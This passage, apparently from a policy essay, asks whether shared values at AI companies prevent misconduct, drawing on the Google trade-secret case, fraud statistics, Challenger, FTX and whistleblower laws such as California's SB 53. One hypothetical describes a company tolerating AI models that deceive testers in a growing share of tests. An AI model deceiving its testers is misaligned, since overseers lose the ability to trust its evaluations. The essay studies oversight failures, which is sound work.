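The original indictment, from 2024, gives the prosecutors' account of how Google found out. Ding had pasted material into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid detection. In December 2023 Google noticed a more recent upload and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, but he did not mention the earlier files. Google searched his network history only after learning, later that month, that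 he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as chief executive of his own company. It then found the main uploads, about 19 months after they began.

If this account is right, Google's monitoring caught one upload but missed hundreds of others, and signing a statement about his own conduct helped him hide them. Specific promises of this kind made people more honest in the tax game. They may still influence most people, but they are not enough to identify a determined liar.

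Escaping notice for so long does not seem to have taken great skill either. The engineer spoke at a conference, which a more careful thief might have avoided. Chhabria called the theft "systematic" and "brazen" at sentencing. But in the earlier ruling he had described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

The convictions establish that Ding stole trade secrets, but not what he believed about Google's values or what he would have done with the files. His lawyer told the jury that he "never used them", "never transferred them" and never tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A person who sincerely cares about honesty may also steal if the temptation is great enough. Courts and companies can sometimes prove a secret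 breach, but they can rarely prove that someone was a concealed member rather than a frustrated one.

### How much fraud stays hidden

Known cases are a biased sample because they include only people who got caught. Bets on Polymarket leave a public record, and company founders need publicity to attract investors. A tester can sign off a test that never took place without leaving a public record or seeking publicity.

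In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated how much fraud by large American companies stays hidden. They studied companies that had to find new auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002. The new auditors had good reason to examine the books closely, so frauds that would normally have stayed hidden were more likely to come out.

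To illustrate the method with invented figures, suppose that fraud comes to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients but at 1% of similar companies that kept their auditors. If both groups committed fraud equally often and the new auditors found all of it, detection in normal times catches one fraud in three. If the new auditors missed some, the true detection rate is lower. But if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies, the method would exaggerate how much fraud stays hidden.

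Dyck and his colleagues concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected in normal times. They estimated that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

These figures don't apply directly to employees of AI companies, because they concern companies that mislead investors, not individuals who steal files or falsify safety tests. If the same detection rate applied, a company that knew of three serious breaches should expect about six more that it didn't know about. The real number could be much higher or lower. A company that has found no breaches has little reason to think there are none unless it knows how good it is at finding them.

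### Whether colleagues notice

Defenders of shared values can reply that colleagues notice things that auditors miss. An auditor may see a tester's paperwork once a year, whereas someone at the next desk sees whether the tester runs the tests, avoids questions or has suddenly become rich. People who care about the company's values will also watch more closely for such signs and take them more seriously.

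An earlier study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), gives this reply some support. In cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, employees exposed about 17% of the frauds, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main US financial regulator, 7%. But most of the frauds came to light in other ways, and the study could not count those that nobody exposed.

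Colleagues may also notice something odd without understanding it. The intern who scanned Ding's card knew that Ding was not in the office, but may have thought scanning it was a harmless favour. Among colleagues who trust one another, many warning signs will have an innocent explanation, which will usually be true.

Acting on every suspicion would harm many honest people. Suppose that 17 of 1,000 employees are concealed members, and that colleagues correctly suspect 60% of them but wrongly suspect 5% of everyone else. They would suspect about ten concealed members and 49 other people, so only about one suspect in six would be a concealed member. A suspicion could justify checking someone's test logs but not firing them.

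Companies could test the reply by recording every confirmed breach and whether audits, colleagues or both had found it. Suppose that audits find 12 breaches, colleagues report 10, and four appear on both lists. If the two methods work independently, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 4 = 30

The company knows of 18 breaches out of an estimated 30, which leaves about 12 hidden. Colleagues found six that the audits had missed, which supports the defenders, but colleagues also missed about two-thirds of the total. If audits and colleagues tend to find the same easy cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. Serious breaches are probably rare enough that several companies would need to combine their records to make such an estimate.

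Staged breaches would be a more direct test. With permission from senior managers, a few volunteers could sign off practice tests they had not run, in projects where a false result could do no harm. The company would record who noticed, how long it took and whether they reported it. Researchers could measure trust in each team beforehand. If shared values make colleagues more alert, teams with strong values and high trust should notice the breaches sooner. If trust instead keeps colleagues from suspecting fraud, those teams should take longer to notice.

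## Can commitment to shared values cause misconduct?

Colleagues who trust one another may overlook a false test report, but it is more worrying that commitment to shared values may lead sincere people to do wrong themselves. They may break rules out of loyalty, feel that good deeds entitle them to a lapse, or gradually come to accept a danger. Employees of an AI company may also conclude that pressing ahead is the responsible choice because a worse company would otherwise win.

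### Wrongdoing on the company's behalf

Unethical pro-organisational behaviour is wrongdoing meant to benefit the organisation rather than the wrongdoer. For example, a tester might hide a failed safety test so that the company can launch before a rival.

In the compliance condition, loyalty raises g because a loyal employee feels the company's losses as their own. In the earlier example, a member with v = 8 and an expected penalty of 5 complied when g was 10. Suppose that member is a tester who finds a fault, and reporting it would delay the company's launch. If loyalty makes the delay feel like a further loss of 6, g rises to 16 and the tester stays silent. Hiring an equally loyal tester with v = 10 would not help. The expected penalty may also be lower for breaches that help the company, since managers have less reason to look for them.

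In studies in China and the United States, employees who identified more strongly with their employer engaged in more unethical behaviour meant to benefit it. They did so partly through moral disengagement, which means finding reasons why one's usual standards don't apply. For example, a tester might call a failed test "noisy" or decide that the launch is the manager's responsibility. The effect was stronger among employees who saw their industry as highly competitive, as many people in AI do.

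Across many studies, though, the link between loyalty and misconduct is weak. *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations* (Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi, 2024) combined 31 samples with 8,861 participants and found an average correlation of 0.19 between identification with an organisation and unethical behaviour meant to benefit it. Differences in identification would therefore account for less than 4% of the variation in this behaviour. The link was somewhat stronger among men, while age and length of service made no significant difference.

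Many people who break rules for their company may really be helping themselves. A salesperson who misleads a customer raises the company's revenue and also earns a commission. *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior* (2024), another meta-analysis, found that such misconduct had an average correlation of 0.33 with traits and attitudes related to self-interest, but only 0.09 with those related to helping others. This suggests that opportunistic members are a bigger source of such misconduct than devoted ones, although the same person can have both motives.

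Unethical leadership is also linked to employees' wrongdoing for the organisation. Harun and Taib (2026), in *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees’ Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, combined 20 results from 12 studies and found a correlation of about 0.28 between the two. They counted bosses as unethical if they were abusive or authoritarian, or if they broke rules themselves to help the company. The results varied far more than chance would explain, but there were too few to test whether culture, industry or anything else was responsible. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals passed over weak results. Almost a third of the 6,892 participants came from a single earlier meta-analysis, Luan, Zhao and colleagues' *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, so less of the evidence is new than the number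 of studies suggests.

### Good deeds as a licence

Moral licensing occurs when people behave worse after doing something good, as if they had earned the right to a lapse. If working for a company with an admirable mission feels like a good deed, employees might feel entitled to cut corners.

List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, tested this by hiring more than 1,500 people for a real job and telling some of them that the employer gave money to charity. Workers who were told this were 24% more likely to shirk their main duties.

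The employer's wording may have mattered a great deal. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) reports that an earlier version of the study found a significant effect only when the employer said it was donating to UNICEF "on behalf of all workers who help us with this project", which let workers take some of the credit. Burbano and Chiles thought few real companies would describe their charity this way. In their own experiment, workers who learned of an employer's good works made fewer false reports of phone calls.

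Burbano and Chiles later ran a larger experiment with 3,907 online workers, described in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (2022). The job was to enter information into the websites of five interior designers, and workers could earn a bonus by also phoning the designers. The researchers secretly owned the websites and phone numbers, so they knew who had done the work. Some workers read that the employer believed in honesty and fairness, and others read that it gave 5% of its profits to social and environmental causes. The researchers also told half the workers that the employer would check 5% of jobs. The table shows the share of workers who claimed a bonus they had not earned.

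| Message about values | No mention of checks | Warning of checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| Honesty and fairness | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| Social and environmental causes | 8.7% | 6.0% |

Neither message increased cheating. Without a warning, both groups that read about values cheated less than the group that did not, though these differences were clear only after the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. With a warning, the messages had little further effect. Burbano and Chiles suggest that workers who expect checks feel less trusted and so are less inclined to see the employer's values as their own.

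Licensing has also replicated badly. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, repeated a random selection of experiments online, with samples two and a half times as large as the originals. Of the 25 findings, 73% had originally shown licensing, but only 8% did in the replications. In 20%, people who had done something good went on to behave better, which psychologists call moral consistency. The original experiments were too small. If the true effects are as weak as the new results suggest, the typical original experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting one.

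Licensing may depend on having an audience. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared experiments in which other people could see what participants did with experiments in which nobody could. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated a medium-sized effect under observation (about half a standard deviation) and none in private. Perhaps a small lapse in front of others does little harm to someone who has built a good reputation. Dependence on an audience would explain why so many online replications failed, but the observed and unobserved experiments also differed in other ways. Rotella and colleagues also excluded experiments in which people took credit for somebody else's good deeds, so their result does not directly settle what happens when an employer gives to charity.

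If they are right, licensing is a poor explanation for secret breaches, such as signing off a test that never took place. It could better explain why a researcher known for caution feels free to argue openly for a shorter test, and why colleagues don't object.

### Getting used to danger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber seals, called O-rings, failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had argued against launching.

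The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because it looked like a typical case of misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the official inquiry seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers who threw caution to the wind". This fits a common theory of organisational wrongdoing, in which decision-makers knowingly do harm because they expect to profit from it. Vaughan (1998) discusses this theory in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*.

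The records led Vaughan to a different conclusion. According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she argued in her 1996 book that managers had broken no rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives. NASA's engineers had expected the O-rings to stay undamaged. When the seals came back from earlier flights partly eroded, engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think it tolerable and approved the next flight. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement, so damage that would once have alarmed them became normal. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

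The space shuttle's safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Shuttles had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Even with a 4% chance of disaster on each flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been 0.96^24, or about 38%.

In Vaughan's account, unlike the loyalty explanation, the engineers did not think they were doing anything wrong. They followed NASA's procedures and shared its standards, but those standards changed over time. When the Thiokol engineers objected, their objection went against years of approvals, and colleagues expected them to prove that the cold made a launch unsafe.

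NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after foam debris damaged its wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles before, and Vaughan found that experts had repeatedly redefined this warning sign as an acceptable risk, the same pattern she had found in the Challenger case. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents and concluded that other corrective measures would not make shuttles safer unless NASA also changed how it managed them.

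The philosopher Robert Allinson disputes the view that nobody did wrong. In *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, he objects that Vaughan treats the disaster as the inevitable product of routine and the administrators as mere cogs. The objection has some force, because the managers heard a clear warning from qualified engineers and could have waited for a warmer day. But people can be to blame for a decision and still have reached it through habits their colleagues shared, so punishing them would not by itself restore the original standard.

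An AI company could drift in the same way. Suppose it allows a model to deceive testers in no more than 1% of tests. A promising model slightly exceeds the limit, staff make a reasoned exception, and nothing bad happens. If each of five launches exceeds the last accepted level by a quarter, the company ends up accepting about 3%, although nobody proposed tripling the limit. To notice the drift, reviewers would have to compare each model with the original limit, not just with its predecessor.

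### The less responsible rival

Employees of several AI companies give a further reason for going ahead, which Jacob Coxon described when he resigned from Anthropic: if their company stopped, a less responsible one would lead. As an argument for a particular company, it runs as follows:

1. The company can either continue developing more powerful AI or stop.
2. If it stops, a less responsible rival will lead.
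3. If it continues, it will lead.
4. Catastrophe is more likely with that rival in the lead than with this company in the lead, even counting the danger that the company adds by racing.
5. The company should choose the option that makes catastrophe less likely.

Therefore, the company should continue.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion must be true if all five premises are. An example with invented figures shows how all five could be true. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if company A leads without competition, 14% if B does and 20% if C does. Each rival still in the race adds three percentage points, because the leader has to hurry. A is currently ahead, with B second.

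| Decision | Leader | Rivals still racing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three continue | A | 2 | 16% |
| Only A stops | B | 1 | 17% |
| Only B stops | A | 1 | 13% |
| Only C stops | A | 1 | 13% |

A is right to continue, because stopping alone would raise the risk from 16% to 17%. B and C are wrong to continue, because either could lower the risk to 13% by stopping. A's justification for continuing depends on its being ahead. If B were leading and all three continued, the risk would be 20%, and A could reduce it to 17% by dropping out.

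The argument cannot be sound for every company that believes it. In any group of companies, at least one has no rival less responsible than itself, so the second premise is false for that company. Only one company can lead, so the third premise can be true of only one. Staff at a company in third place may therefore prefer a weaker version of the argument, in which staying near the front lets them influence regulators and rivals. This version avoids the problem with the third premise, but the second is still false for at least one company.

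A company's sincerity doesn't help it find out whether it is the exception. Its staff see their own precautions every day and hear about rivals mainly when something goes wrong, so people at all three companies could honestly rank their own first. Outsiders who could inspect all three would be better placed to judge. Staff could also write down in advance what evidence would convince them that a rival was more responsible, and what they would do then. The first premise leaves out the coordinated slowdown that Coxon hoped for.

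Continuing to develop AI is not misconduct in itself, but the argument can make misconduct look like a duty. If losing the lead could mean catastrophe, a tester whose main goal is to prevent one has a reason to hide a failed test that might delay a launch. Raising v strengthens that reason unless the tester values honest testing for its own sake.

### FTX and effective altruism

The fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX raises the same problem outside AI development. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he wanted to get rich to give his money away. Several of his closest colleagues belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. FTX collapsed in November 2022, after his trading firm, Alameda Research, had spent billions of dollars of FTX customers' money. A federal jury in New York convicted him on seven counts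 of fraud and conspiracy in 2023. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who sentenced him to 25 years in prison, found that customers had lost $8 billion.

Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at the trial that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, someone who judges actions by how much good they do overall, and thought that rules against lying and stealing did not fit this view. She also testified that when she joined Alameda she would not have believed she would later send lenders false balance sheets, but that she gradually became more comfortable with it. Her account resembles the slide that Vaughan described, except that Ellison knew the balance sheets were false. She had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, which gave her a reason to emphasise Bankman-Fried's influence.

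According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried also said he would accept a coin toss that might destroy the world if winning made the world more than twice as good. If winning made it 2.1 times as good, the average result would be 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05, slightly better than leaving the world alone. But the world would have less than a 0.1% chance of surviving ten such bets. A person who reasons like this could want to help everyone and still take risks that nearly everyone would refuse.

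None of this establishes that altruism caused the fraud. Judge Kaplan said at sentencing that Bankman-Fried had wanted great political influence, a common motive among rich people. Days after FTX collapsed, in messages to the journalist Kelsey Piper, Bankman-Fried seemed to agree that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He may have pretended to share the values, held them sincerely but reasoned badly, or done some of each. Other cryptocurrency executives committed fraud without any such philosophy, including Alex Mashinsky, the founder of the lender Celsius, who pleaded guilty in 2024.

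People with the same values also behaved differently. In early 2018, about half of Alameda's staff left after a dispute over how Bankman-Fried ran the firm. Many of them were effective altruists too, and Time magazine reported in 2023 that some had warned leaders of the movement about him. The warnings concerned his management and honesty, not the later theft from customers, but they suggest that the movement's leaders had reason to be cautious about a donor who shared their aims.

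Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organisations, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. In 2024 it announced that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at the charity had known about the fraud, but it did not publish the full findings. This result doesn't settle whether the movement's ideas or its trust in a generous member made the fraud easier. The same year, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, doubted that the fraud came from a careful calculation about doing good, citing research suggesting that white-collar criminals often act without much deliberation. He had advised Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, so he was well informed but not neutral.

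The FTX case therefore shows that a shared commitment to doing good does not guarantee honesty. We cannot tell from this one case whether effective altruists commit fraud more or less often than other people, because that would require comparing many companies, including those where nothing went wrong.

### Is loyalty harmful only in bad companies?

Defenders of shared values can reply that loyalty does harm only where the values a company practises are poor. An employee devoted to a company that rewards honesty will be honest, because hiding a failed test would betray what the company stands for. FTX fits this reply. It espoused generosity, but John Ray, who ran it in bankruptcy, told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". The reply also fits research on people who put their group first. They were less inclined to cheat for themselves and more inclined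 to cheat for their organisation, but those who saw being moral as central to their identity were less drawn to cheating for the organisation than the others.

The Challenger case is harder to explain this way. The engineers Vaughan studied worked under pressure to keep launching, which a defender could count as a poor enacted value. But NASA also had elaborate safety procedures, and its engineers followed them. If a defender treats any harm done by a company's loyal staff as proof that its enacted values are poor, no case could ever count against the reply.

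To test it fairly, researchers would have to rate a company's enacted values before looking for misconduct. They could use past decisions, such as how often managers had delayed a launch after a failed test. They would then measure employees' commitment and use audits to count breaches. If E is the rating of enacted values, from 0 to 1, a simple model is

effect of one more unit of commitment on breaches = b + d × E

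Suppose b = 4 and d = −5, with breaches counted per 100 employees. An extra unit of commitment is then associated with three more breaches where E is 0.2, and with half a breach fewer where E is 0.9. Defenders predict this pattern. They would be wrong if commitment were still associated with more breaches in the best-rated companies.

The researchers should count breaches that help the company separately from those that hurt it. The experiments with online workers measured only cheating against the employer, which loyalty ought to reduce. Many of a company's staff might mislead a regulator on its behalf even if none of them ever steal from it, and a combined count could hide this.

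An experiment could also test whether commitment causes misconduct or merely coincides with it. Researchers could remind some teams of their duty to the company and others of their duty to the people its products affect, then plant a fault that would delay a launch if anyone reported it. If the first group reported the fault less often, even at companies with a good record of delaying launches, that would be strong evidence against the defenders' reply.

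## Do outside rules and protected reporting supply what values lack?

An employee who finds a fault can tell a manager, but if the manager ignores it, shared values give the employee no further way to stop the launch. Outside rules could help by punishing a company that breaks its safety promises, which raises s, the penalty for a breach in the compliance condition. They could also protect an employee who tells somebody with the power to act. This raises p, the chance of detection in the same condition, and reduces what the employee has to lose by reporting.

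### When breaking a promise breaks no law

Many whistleblower laws protect only people who report illegal conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that this leaves a gap at AI companies. A company might release a model without following its own safety policy, which could be dangerous without being illegal. An employee who reported it could lose their job and have no legal claim. The report suggests that legislators consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports.

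Contracts also kept people quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The agreement forbade anyone who signed to mention that it existed, so an outsider who heard no complaints could not tell whether former staff had none or were barred from voicing them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence in the company's approach to safety, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from the terms.

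In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to drop agreements that banned criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. All four were requests to the companies, so employees still depended on their employers' goodwill.

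### What California's law protects

California has since made some of these requests law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

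For the largest companies, SB 53 closes part of the gap that Bommasani and colleagues described, because violating a published framework is now illegal. A person's level of protection for reporting a problem depends on their job. The table follows the interpretation in the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

| Who reports | A breach of SB 53 | A catastrophic risk with no breach of the law |
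|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Not protected | Not protected |

It is unclear how many people the first row covers. A court might count everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. The exclusion of contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. However, some who work full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are employees.

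SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. If a tester believes that a chatbot's medical advice will kill hundreds of people, one at a time, SB 53 does not protect a report about this unless the company is also breaking a law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, covers significant harm to even one person.

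Within its scope, SB 53 has some strong provisions. Large developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must tell those who report, every month, what the company has done in response. Directors must see the reports every quarter, except for any director accused in a report. If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. This would help someone whose employer claimed to have fired them for mishandling information.

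Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more.

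Even if an employee follows every reporting step correctly, the report might not stop a dangerous launch. California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act when no law has been broken, and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change course.

### Europe, Illinois and Washington

The European Union lets more people report. In November 2025 its AI Office opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those who can use it, anonymously if they wish. According to Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, people with no professional connection to a company can use a separate complaints tool, but not anonymously.

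The EU opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act before its law protected the people who used it from retaliation. That protection was to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirmed that the AI Office began enforcing the Act on the same day. The office can demand documents, inspect models and fine the makers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

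An example with invented figures shows how much the size of the fine matters. Suppose that obeying a rule would delay a launch and cost a company €50 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be far less than that, even if detection were certain. If the company's turnover is €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected fine is €30 million, so breaking the rule is still cheaper. If an insider also has an independent 10% chance of reporting the breach, the chance of detection rises to 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%, and the expected fine rises to €87 million, which makes obeying the rule cheaper. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a company also has to consider lawsuits and its reputation.

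In July 2026, Illinois passed a law modelled largely on those of California and New York. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports. The whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

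Senator Chuck Grassley proposed the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect contractors as well as employees who report serious dangers to public safety or breaches of the law. In December 2025, the White House issued an executive order discouraging states from regulating AI. Federal law can override SB 53, so Congress could strengthen the protection that Californian employees have or take it away.

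### Thirty people who reported

Laws like these achieve little if nobody comes forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what moves people to do so. It uses 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent 90 minutes to three hours researching each one, using interviews and press reports, and compared different people's accounts because whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble.

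At least 26 of the 30 (87%) appeared to have acted partly for moral reasons. Many had other motives too. At least ten held a grudge, and eight stood to gain financially. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. The ranges reflect cases in which the sources were inconclusive.

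Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an office that would receive reports about AI companies. They want it to accept anonymous tips, protect whistleblowers' identities, advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation, and have enough staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs a similar programme for financial misconduct, received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year and rewarded only 47 people. Beri and Baker also recommend banning retaliation, setting penalties high enough to make lawbreaking unprofitable, and paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty.

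A reward could move an opportunistic member to report, but SB 53 offers none. If California paid the Commission's rate of 10% to 30% on its maximum penalty of $1 million, the reward would be between $100,000 and $300,000, which is little to someone who might lose shares worth millions.

Most of the people who reported in these cases seem to have cared about doing right, which partly supports the defenders of shared values. But because the sample includes only people who reported, it cannot show how many others saw wrongdoing and kept quiet, or whether good values made reporting more likely. Suppose 1,000 people discover serious wrongdoing, and it troubles the consciences of 900.

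| | Discover wrongdoing | Report it | Share who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally troubled | 900 | 26 | 2.9% |
| Not morally troubled | 100 | 4 | 4.0% |

In this example, as in the real sample, 26 of the 30 people who report have moral motives. Yet 97% of the troubled people stay silent, and troubled people are slightly less likely to report than the others. Beri and Baker acknowledge the problem and looked for information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but found too little to publish. Their sample also favours famous cases, which probably explains why only four of the 30 sought anonymity.

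### Promises that a company can rewrite

SB 53 can hold a company to its framework only as far as the framework contains firm promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard, and gave less credit for "may" than for "will". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

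One criterion was risk culture, meaning practices such as training and safety drills that keep staff alert to danger. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less, while NVIDIA scored highest with 75%. Another was speak-up culture, which covers whether staff can report problems safely. Anthropic and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. Most of the others scored 10% or less. OpenAI got 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but did not promise to protect people from retaliation. (SaferAI, the group that carried out the evaluation, had helped G42 write its framework.)

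Anthropic earned its score by promising an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about the officer in charge of the policy to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public, as OpenAI's agreements had.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, and their conduct may be better or worse. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had led people to expect. A company that protects its staff well may also score low because it hasn't published how.

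Companies can also weaken firm promises. In February 2025 a draft of xAI's framework committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. The final version, in August, dropped this commitment and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework replaced the names of the councils that reviewed its decisions with "appropriate governance function". Neither company clearly explained these changes. A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises could encourage more such editing, because a company that says only that it "may" do something breaks no promise by not doing it.

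In February 2026, Anthropic changed a more important promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough, but version 3 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic made a form of the argument about the less responsible rival, saying that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. In the new version, the company separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular public reports on risk.

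Anthropic may be right, and Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining its reasoning at length. The previous version also contained an exception, under which Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor was going ahead without equivalent ones. But a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and pausing would hurt mainly because rivals carry on. If the company can withdraw the promise for that reason, outsiders can rely on it only while keeping it does the company little harm. An employee who joined because of the pledge could do nothing to enforce it.

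SB 53 would not have prevented such a change. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. Even this duty may not have applied to Anthropic's policy, because in December 2025 the company had published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues considered the older policy more comprehensive. A company can therefore leave its most ambitious promises out of the document that legally binds it.

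A stronger rule would require a company to give notice before changing its policy, or to get consent from a body that does not profit from the launch. It could also apply weaker terms only to models whose training had not yet begun. Each measure would make it harder to correct a bad policy quickly, which matters when the technology changes so fast.

### When a fine becomes a price

Some critics think sanctions can weaken the motives that make people behave well. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), for example, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. When six of the centres introduced a fine of about $3, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see the extra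 time as something they could buy.

Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick found a similar effect in a setting closer to an AI company. In experiments they reported in 1999, people played managers in a polluting industry that had agreed to reduce its emissions. Those who faced a small penalty with little chance of detection kept the agreement less often than those who faced no penalty. They were also more likely to treat the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one. Stronger penalties increased cooperation.

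The compliance condition shows how this could happen. Suppose that following a norm requires a sacrifice of 7, and that a member gives the value behind the norm a weight of v = 8, but any penalty, however small, halves that weight.

| Expected penalty | Member with v = 8 at first | Member with v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8: complies | 0: breaks the norm |
| 1 | 4 + 1 = 5: breaks the norm | 1: breaks the norm |
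| 8 | 4 + 8 = 12: complies | 8: complies |

The weak penalty is the worst of the three, because it weakens the sincere member's ethical conduct without deterring the other member. If AI companies react as these managers did, California's small fines could do some harm, but the much larger European fines probably would not.

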